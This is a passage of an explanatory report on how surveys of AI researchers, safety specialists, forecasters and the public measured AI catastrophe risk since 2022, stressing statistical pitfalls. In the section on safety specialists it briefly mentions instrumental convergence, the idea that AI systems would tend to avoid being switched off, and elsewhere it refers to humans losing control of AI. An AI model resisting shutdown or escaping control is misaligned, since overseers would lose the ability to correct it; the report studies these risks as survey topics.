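# How expert and public judgments of AI catastrophe risk have changed since 2022

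## How judgments of AI catastrophe risk are measured

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, survey researchers have repeatedly asked AI researchers, forecasters and the public how likely they think such a catastrophe is, or how much it worries them. Many people in the field have their own estimate, which they call their p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

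Well-known people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span nearly the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, at 99.99% and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". They may not be estimating the same event, since some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control over society. A few famous people's views also reveal little about those of a whole profession or country, which have to be measured with surveys, and surveys on this subject are unusually easy to misread.

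### Who answers

"AI researchers" here means people who publish in AI venues, most of whom do not specialise in safety. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of this group up to that time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. They warn that such people know the technology well but have no known special skill at forecasting.

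AI safety specialists, whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, are a much smaller group. The number of them in a sample can affect its results, because respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates.

Some surveys define "expert" more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. A LEAP expert may never have trained a model, so a difference between LEAP's results and those of a survey of conference authors may be due to who was surveyed.

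Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They either finished in the top 2% in a given year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or performed very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The tournament and the site both dealt mainly with geopolitics. A good record there does not by itself prove skill at forecasting AI decades ahead, and nobody can score those forecasts yet. In 2022, as Hadshar recounts, 80 superforecasters joined 89 experts in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on long-range questions about extinction and other catastrophic risks.

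"The public" usually means a sample of adults that pollsters weight to resemble the national population, but these samples vary. LEAP's 1,400 public members are mostly people who had shown unusual commitment in earlier studies. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, while Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, aims for ten to fifteen minutes on its regular panel.

### Probability, concern and priority

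Survey researchers ask these groups three kinds of questions. The most demanding kind requires respondents to give a probability. Grace and colleagues had respondents type in the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

Questions about concern are easier to answer but harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Someone may choose "more concerned" while thinking of jobs or schoolwork rather than extinction. Naming extinction in the question helps, but people are often concerned about things that are very unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) lists asteroids, infertility and alien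 invasion alongside AI among the threats that worried Americans, and cites one estimate that puts the chance of extinction by asteroid at about one in a million.

A third approach is to have respondents rank AI against other things, which gives a rough measure of priority. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without a list to choose from, the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. About 9% named AI, close to the 10% who named natural disasters. Respondents who didn't name AI may still think it dangerous. For example, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, but the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics at 15% each, would leave AI off the list.

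The most common error in comparing judgments of AI risk is to confuse the share of people who are concerned with the probability people assign to a catastrophe. In one poll, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction, while in a survey of AI researchers the median probability given for it was 5%. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability, so together they don't show that the public is nine times as pessimistic. Both could be true of the same group. If a thousand people all put the chance of extinction at 5%, and 460 of them found that alarming, 46% would be concerned. People can also interpret the same probability very differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or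 a drug.

Estimates of catastrophe risk are only fairly comparable if they share the same wording, time horizon and date. Wording matters because "catastrophe" can refer to events of very different sizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and the public all considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This includes AI-caused extinction, so a consistent person must consider such a catastrophe at least as likely as that extinction over the same period. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. False information is among the five areas with the most severe expected harms, which suggests that "catastrophic" covers much more than human extinction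 there.

Time horizons differ just as much. The question from Grace and colleagues quoted above has no deadline, while Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His estimate can't be directly compared with answers to that question. When a question has a fixed end date, the period it covers shrinks each year. "By 2100" covered 78 years in 2022 and covers 74 in 2026, so the same answer in both years implies a slightly higher risk per year.

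Surveys that ask nearly the same question can still be hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University, adapting the extinction question that Grace and colleagues had put to AI researchers. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. However, the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. The organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to the question and offered ranges instead of letting respondents give any number. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference between AI researchers and other people.

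A percentage from a forecasting survey may not be a probability. LEAP's participants predicted what share of the panel would judge in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on an online forum, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability, and the institute corrected its wording. For example, a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning.

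### Medians, means and thresholds

Suppose five people estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, in percent, as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The median is the middle answer, 5. The mean is the total divided by the number of people, 38 ÷ 5 = 7.6. A year later the same five people answer 1, 2, 5, 30 and 60. The median is still 5, but the mean has risen to 19.6.

| Made-up example | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
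| Answers (%) | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 2, 5, 30, 60 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 7.6 | 19.6 |
| Share answering 10% or more | 40% | 40% |
| Share answering 25% or more | 0% | 40% |

Two of the five respondents have become far more pessimistic, but the median has not changed. The share answering 10% or more has not changed either, because both of them had already answered at least 10%. The median can also move much more than the mean. If only the middle respondent changes, from 5% to 9%, the median nearly doubles while the mean rises from 7.6% to 8.4%.

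Real answers about AI tend to be lopsided in this way, with many low numbers and a long tail of high ones, so means are usually well above medians. The choice of statistic can therefore change the conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%. It is defensible to say that AI researchers did not change their view, based on the median, or that they became less pessimistic, based on the mean, but either summary is of little use without the other.

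### Chance and wording

Sampling error is the difference, due to chance, between a sample and the population it was drawn from. If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen adults and half say they are concerned, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin for the change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance.

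Estimates of extinction risk are noisier still, because people disagree widely. On the extinction question that Grace and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around the mean) was about 22 points among 149 respondents in 2022 and 23 points among 1,321 in 2023. Dividing each by the square root of the number of respondents gives a typical error in the mean of 1.8 points for 2022 and 0.6 for 2023. The mean would have had to shift by nearly 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a smaller change in opinion could easily have gone undetected.

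Larger samples reduce sampling error but not framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by a question's wording or by what comes before it. Grace and colleagues measured several framing effects by giving random halves of their sample different versions of a question. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a year, they predicted a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task within 17 years. When they were given a number of years and asked for a probability, their answers implied 34 years. Asking about all "occupations" instead of all "tasks" pushed the date back by about 70 years, although the two events sound almost the same.

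Very small probabilities are the hardest to measure. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction before 2100. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent said 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about follow-up work to the 2022 tournament, describes a pattern that may partly explain the difference, in which people mostly treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it once someone makes them think about it.

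This effect of question wording is a reason to be wary of taking a 2% or 5% estimate at face value. It matters less for measuring change, because if the same wording raises answers by a similar amount every year, the difference between years is largely unaffected.

### New samples and returning panels

Most polls that track opinion are repeated cross-sections, which put the same question to a fresh sample each time. A change in who answers can therefore look like a change of mind. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents put the risk at 5% and the other 20, who work on AI safety, put it at 30%. The mean is 10%. If 40 of the 100 respondents to the next survey work on AI safety, the mean rises to 15%, even though nobody has changed their view.

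Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023, so a change in the results could reflect the different sample rather than a change in opinion. They checked whether the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences differed from the rest, and in the comparisons they made, opinions were very similar. This suggests that adding venues had little effect, but it doesn't show what non-respondents think, and only 15% of those invited took part. The researchers kept their invitations vague about the subject to avoid attracting people who were already worried, and they found no sign of a large bias.

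A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show how individuals change their minds. Murphy and colleagues call LEAP the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts from LEAP's first and eighth waves on a question about AI's eventual impact relative to past technologies. It reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown a small net shift but not that people were moving in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that following the same experts over time may help to separate real updating from noise.

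Panels have their own problems. Some participants drop out, and the number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% after that. Once the institute publishes results, participants can see how others answered and may move their own answers closer to the group's. The experts who responded also differed from those invited. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences by giving underrepresented groups more weight, and their main results barely changed. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how worried a person was when invited.

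### Moving together, converging, diverging

Measuring how expert and public judgments have changed since 2022 means finding out whether the level of risk each group perceives rose, fell or stayed the same, when any change happened, and whether the gap between the groups grew or shrank.

Two groups move together if their answers shift in the same direction over the same period. They converge if the gap between them narrows, and diverge if it widens. Groups can move together while also converging or diverging. For example, if experts go from 5% to 10% while the public goes from 10% to 12%, both groups have moved up and the gap between them has narrowed. Whether the gap narrows can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If one group rises from 1% to 2% and another from 10% to 11%, the difference stays at nine percentage points, but the ratio falls from 10 to 5.5.

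The direction of change is easier to compare than the size of the gap between the public and experts. Rising public concern and rising expert probabilities show movement in the same direction despite their different units, but measuring the gap requires asking both groups the same question. Linking a change to a particular event requires surveys shortly before and after it, and expert surveys are infrequent. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety all appeared between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a difference between the survey results cannot be attributed to any one of these events.

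Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are one-offs. Two of the few recurring series it found come from the polling firm YouGov. One covers losing work to automation and the other whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but neither covers catastrophe.

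## What surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists show

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers about catastrophe in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. The 2022 survey closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the 2023 survey opened ten months after, so they make a useful before-and-after comparison. Between the two, researchers' forecast for when AI will outperform humans at every task moved up by 13 years, but their median estimate of the chance that this turns out extremely badly did not change.

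### How the survey works

The 2016 survey went to people who had published at either of two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2015. It received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later survey that borrowed from its methods. For the next round, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers listed everyone who had published at the same conferences in 2021. They randomly assigned some of these researchers to another team's survey and wrote to about 4,271 of the rest, of whom 738 (17%) responded.

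In 2023 the organisers added four more venues and stopped sharing the list. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that they found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked. They first offered $50 to one group of about a thousand researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a clearly higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of those reached.

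The survey software gives each respondent a random subset of the questions. This keeps the survey to about 16 minutes but means some results come from far fewer people than the headline total.

### The chance of an "extremely bad" outcome

Only one of the catastrophe questions goes back to 2016. For this question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The survey defines this as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

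| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad": median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad": mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 10% or more | not reported | 48% | 38% |
| "Extremely good": median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

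The fall in the mean for "extremely bad" after 2022 therefore only reversed an earlier rise, but it is too large to be due to chance. The share of respondents who gave that outcome a probability of 10% or more fell by 10 percentage points. With 559 people answering in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, random variation alone would rarely shift that share by more than 4.5 points.

The mean probabilities of "extremely bad" and "extremely good" outcomes both fell, the latter from 24% to 23%, so the change doesn't show that researchers had become more hopeful. The probability moved to the three milder outcomes in between, and Grace and colleagues describe the change as a slight move away from both extremes.

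The 2022 figure may also be the outlier. That year 27% of respondents quit the survey before the end, compared with 5% in 2023. If those who quit were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 mean was too high and some of the later fall was not a real change in opinion, but nobody knows whether they were. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions between the two surveys, which can shift answers.

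Researchers' estimates vary enormously, though the median has remained steady. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. In 2023, one in ten put it at 25% or more, according to Grace and colleagues. Many respondents who leaned towards optimism or pessimism still saw some chance of the opposite extreme. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

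### Asking directly about extinction

"Extremely bad" is vague, so in 2022 AI Impacts added questions about a more specific event, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each respondent sees one of three versions. In the first, respondents estimate how likely "future AI advances" are to cause this event. The second covers only one cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, repeats the first but adds "within the next 100 years".

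| Version | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Share giving 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean answers to the two direct questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. One rose by half a point and the other fell by about a point, both well within the range of chance. The 2022 samples, of 149 and 162 people, were too small to reveal a modest change. But on the first version, a five-point fall like the one on the older "extremely bad" question would be hard to reconcile with the data. The results of the direct questions therefore differ from those of the older one, and the safest reading of the two together is that there was no clear change.

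In both years, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. This is logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. When this first happened, AI Impacts suggested two explanations. The difference might be noise, since different people answered each version of the question, or it might come from a known bias in which a specific story seems more likely than a general one because it is easier to picture.

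Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the 2023 data. The two means were 3.2 points apart, and with samples of 1,321 and 661 people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points. Adding a few words about how the disaster happens therefore seems to be enough to double the median, which is a larger effect than any change in opinion between 2022 and 2023.

Question format also affects the estimates. In 2023 the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was 16%, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, which should include extinction, was only 9%. People may give a lower figure for the last outcome when they have to divide 100% among five. Comparing the 9% from one year with the 16% from another would suggest a false trend.

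### Why the risk did not rise as the dates moved closer

Each respondent forecasts when AI will outperform humans at every task by giving three pairs of dates and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it moved to 2047 in little more than a year. Grace and colleagues tested this 13-year shift among respondents who had seen one version of the question and found it far larger than chance would explain.

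Forecasts for the automation of every occupation moved even more, from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were expected sooner than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of AI outperforming humans at everything moved only from 2029 to 2027, which was still later than the 2016 respondents' answer of 2025. The largest changes were in forecasts for the most distant and least clearly defined milestones.

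Even so, 13 years is a big revision, and a shorter wait leaves less time to make AI safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most famous researchers, publicly became more worried about the danger in this period, but the median researcher apparently did not. There are several possible reasons for this.

One possible explanation for the stable median is that people answer in round numbers. People who see a small but real risk often say 5%, and hardly anyone says 6%, so the median falls within a large group of identical answers and is slow to move. Rounding did conceal a change on the "extremely bad" question, but that change was a fall, which makes the result harder to explain. Rounding concealed very little on the direct extinction questions, where the means barely moved either. In both years, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points on the first version and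 29 on the second.

A better explanation is that the questions are mostly about risks that don't depend on when high-level machine intelligence arrives. Respondents answer the "extremely bad" question on the assumption that it will arrive, so someone who now expects it in 2047 rather than 2060 need not change their answer. The two extinction questions from 2022 have no deadline. Even the version with a 100-year limit would have been a weak test if AI Impacts had used it in both years, because 2047 and 2060 both fall well within the limit. Respondents who saw this version in 2023 gave a mean of 14.4%, against 16.2% for those who saw no deadline, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They seem to think that if AI destroys humanity at all, it will probably do so within a century.

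This can explain why the estimates did not have to rise, but not why researchers gave so little weight to the lost preparation time. Perhaps they never expected the extra years to help much. Or ChatGPT and its successors may have reassured some people about how AI behaves while alarming others about how fast it was improving. The survey had no question about why respondents chose their answers, so both explanations are guesses. Answers to a yearly question about extinction by 2050 would be far more sensitive to changing timelines.

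The third possibility is that the 2023 sample was less worried because it included authors from four new venues. Grace and colleagues compared forecast dates between the old and new venues. The dates for AI outperforming humans at every task differed by about a quarter of a year, so the new venues cannot account for the 13-year shift. The published table does not cover extinction, however, and less worried respondents from the new venues could have masked a rise in concern about it.

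The difference between the two groups would have to be large. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two conferences. If their mean extinction estimate had risen from about 16% to 20% while the overall mean stayed at 16%, the mean for everyone else would have to be about 11%. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how similar the groups were on most other questions that Grace and colleagues compared.

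Surveying the same people again would show whether their views had changed. To make this possible, AI Impacts included in its 2022 survey everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by another team, and asked them the questions they had answered before. But its account of the 2022 results covers only the main sample.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues on the 2019 team, compares the answers 49 researchers gave in 2016 and 2019 about when AI would reach human level, and finds no significant change. If anything, the predicted dates moved slightly later. With 49 people, the comparison could only have detected a large shift. It also ended three years before ChatGPT and did not cover extinction. Still, the result makes the jump in timelines between 2022 and 2023 look more like a response to something that happened in that period than ordinary drift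 in people's guesses.

Answers to other questions in the survey also suggest that researchers' concern was stable after ChatGPT. The share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more barely changed between 2022 and 2023, though it had been 19 points lower in 2016. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a powerful AI may give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 54% in 2023. In both years, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

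The median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome followed the same pattern, halving between 2016 and 2022 and then holding steady. On most of these measures, researchers had become more cautious before ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts did not survey them between 2016 and 2022, so its data cannot show when in those six years their views changed.

### Objections to the survey

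Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the questions presuppose existential danger. He has a point about some of them. Respondents to the "extremely bad" question must assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, and a researcher who thinks this will never happen cannot say so there. Respondents can say so in the questions about dates, where some typed "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues counted as 100 million years. Naming extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome may also make extinction seem more plausible.

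But respondents who see no danger can enter zero, as a quarter of all respondents did in 2022. The survey also covers much more than extinction. In 2023, about half the respondents rated how much concern 11 more varied scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's reply to critics, adds that these respondents saw questions about misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Comparing their later answers with everyone else's would directly test Dietterich's objection. Grace also describes testing the questions on people who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

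Most of the reply deals with a different suspicion, that worried researchers are more likely to take part. Grace starts with people who quit or skip questions. In 2023 about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and 95% of those who finished answered the extinction question. If everyone missing at each step were among the least worried, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Answers cluster at round numbers, which makes the median hard to bias but also slow to reflect changes in opinion.

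This defence is weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents dropped out. This matters more for measuring change than for the 5% figure itself, because any comparison with 2023 depends on both surveys.

The 85% who did not respond are a bigger worry. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the survey did not mention extinction until its third page. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under the names and logos of different institutions, including some known for their work on AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she cautions that this was not a careful experiment.

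The most convincing reply to the concern that alarmed people were more likely to take the survey comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to join a survey to raise the alarm about it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given it "a great deal" of thought, so safety specialists probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample.

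Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and their median extinction estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for those with first degrees from Europe or North America. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate or leave it unchanged.

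None of this rules out a bias linked to opinion rather than to job or gender. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Only 12 replied, and two objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

Another objection is that people who say 5% may mean something far smaller, as the experiment with lightning odds suggests some members of the public do. Grace doubts this, arguing that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. If 5% meant "almost impossible", it would also be unclear what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. These arguments are reasonable, but AI Impacts has not tested them by giving AI researchers the same examples of rare events.

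Grace acknowledges that the extinction questions include "disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote in that they had risks other than extinction in mind. The survey cannot separate extinction from these other outcomes, so a 5% median for "extinction or something comparably bad" could go with a much lower figure for everybody dying. Headlines usually omit this, and news stories that call the result a 5% chance of extinction overstate what researchers said.

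Grace and colleagues also review several surveys by other teams, which provide a check on their own results. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question, with a differently worded definition of advanced AI, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 language-processing researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed 216 computer science professors and found 72% optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% pessimistic.

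The finding that a large minority of researchers take the risk seriously is therefore not an artifact of AI Impacts' questions. The exact figure of 5% is less reliable, because a different team using slightly different wording got 2%. AI Impacts' surveys are still useful for measuring change because their wording has stayed consistent. The data are public, and Tom Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* came with free software that lets anyone redo the analysis.

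### Researchers since 2023

AI Impacts has released the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that the expected dates moved closer again and that researchers were still worried, but it doesn't show whether their median estimate of the chance of extinction had finally changed. The survey took place before the advances of 2025 and 2026, so it could not have captured researchers' reactions to them.

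AI Impacts puts the size of a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues at 53% above that of its own 2023 survey, which would mean about 4,250 respondents. The response rate was 4%, much lower than that of the AI Impacts survey. Grace argues that the organisers also did less to prevent or measure bias, though she isn't a neutral judge because she runs the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan's team used its own method of selecting people, so its results could not extend AI Impacts' series even if the wording matched.

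### Safety specialists

AI researchers differ in how well they know the arguments about catastrophe, and some have never come across them. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their concern and their familiarity with ideas from AI safety. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

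AI Impacts' data show the same pattern, though it is unclear how strongly. On the direct extinction questions in 2023, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. For the "extremely bad" question, Grace and colleagues publish two conflicting comparisons. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median for both groups is 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median cannot be 5%, so one of the tables contains an error unless they define the groups differently. The medians from the extinction questions are safer to use.

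Neither survey shows that learning about safety makes people more worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

Safety specialists give even higher estimates. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses. He asked how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss is because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%. He did not ask about extinction specifically.

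A February 2026 survey of 59 summit attendees found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100.

Whether specialists have become more or less pessimistic since 2021 depends on which of the 2021 questions is used as the baseline. Their estimate rose from 20% to 25% compared with the first question, but fell from 30% to 25% compared with the second. The time frames also differ. Bensinger's questions had no end date and covered any drastic loss of the future's value, which could include a world where humanity survives but never flourishes, while the 2026 question covered only the period up to 2100.

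The groups also included different kinds of people, since those who attend a summit do not necessarily work on AI risk full time. Both groups were very small. The attendees were not a random sample of specialists, but even if they had been, the margin of error on the 2026 mean would be about 8 points either way if the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points.

The gap between specialists and other AI researchers is much clearer than any change among the specialists. The AI Impacts question closest to the 2026 one set a 100-year limit and had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in 2023. The summit attendees' median was five times as high, and their mean was more than twice as high. Both ratios are approximate because the surveys were more than two years apart and worded differently, but the wording effects seen among researchers are too small to close the gap. Some of the gap must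 come from who chooses safety work, because people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to work on preventing one.

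## What repeated polls of the public show

AI researchers' median estimate of the risk did not change between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the American public became much more uneasy about AI over roughly the same period. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38% to 52% in less than eight months, then stayed near that level for three years. But concern that AI will end the human race fell after 2023, and by April 2026 it was back to about where it started.

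Three poll series have repeated a question often enough to track changes in public opinion. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists all six results for its question about AI in daily life. The other two series are from YouGov, which has asked Americans one question about extinction and Britons another.

| Survey dates | US: more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (sample size) | US: very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (sample size) | Britain: chose robots or AI among up to three likeliest causes of human extinction |
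|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | | 5% |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | | |
| February 2022 | | | 7% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | | |
| Early April 2023 | | 46% (20,810) | |
| Mid-2023 | | | 17% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | | |
| 20 November 2023 | | 43% (1,989) | |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | | |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | 36% (1,110) | |
| March 2025 | | 37% | |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | | |
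| 27–30 June 2025 | | 43% (1,112) | |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | | 45% (1,099) | |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% (3,488) | | |

### Concern about AI in daily life

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 15 percentage points between November 2021 and June 2026. Fourteen of those points came between mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the start of August 2023.

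A change of wording cannot explain the jump, because Pew Research Center worded the question the same way in December 2022 and August 2023. The 2021 version was different. It opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The method did not change between the two later polls either, since everyone on the panel answered online until June 2024. Some members have answered by telephone since then, but the result moved by only a point between 2023 and 2024.

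Most of the increase came from a decline in the middle answer. The share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 15% to 10%. Most people who became more concerned than excited probably had mixed feelings before, although these totals don't show how individuals' answers changed.

Every reading since then has been between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the margin for a change between two equally precise surveys is about 2.5 points, so these movements could all be due to chance.

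When the share of people who say they are more concerned than excited about AI stays flat, worry may still be growing, because people who already give that answer have no stronger one to choose. For example, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose by one point over the same period.

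### Concern about extinction

YouGov first asked Americans its extinction question in early April 2023. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned. The preceding question had mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might well have made people more anxious.

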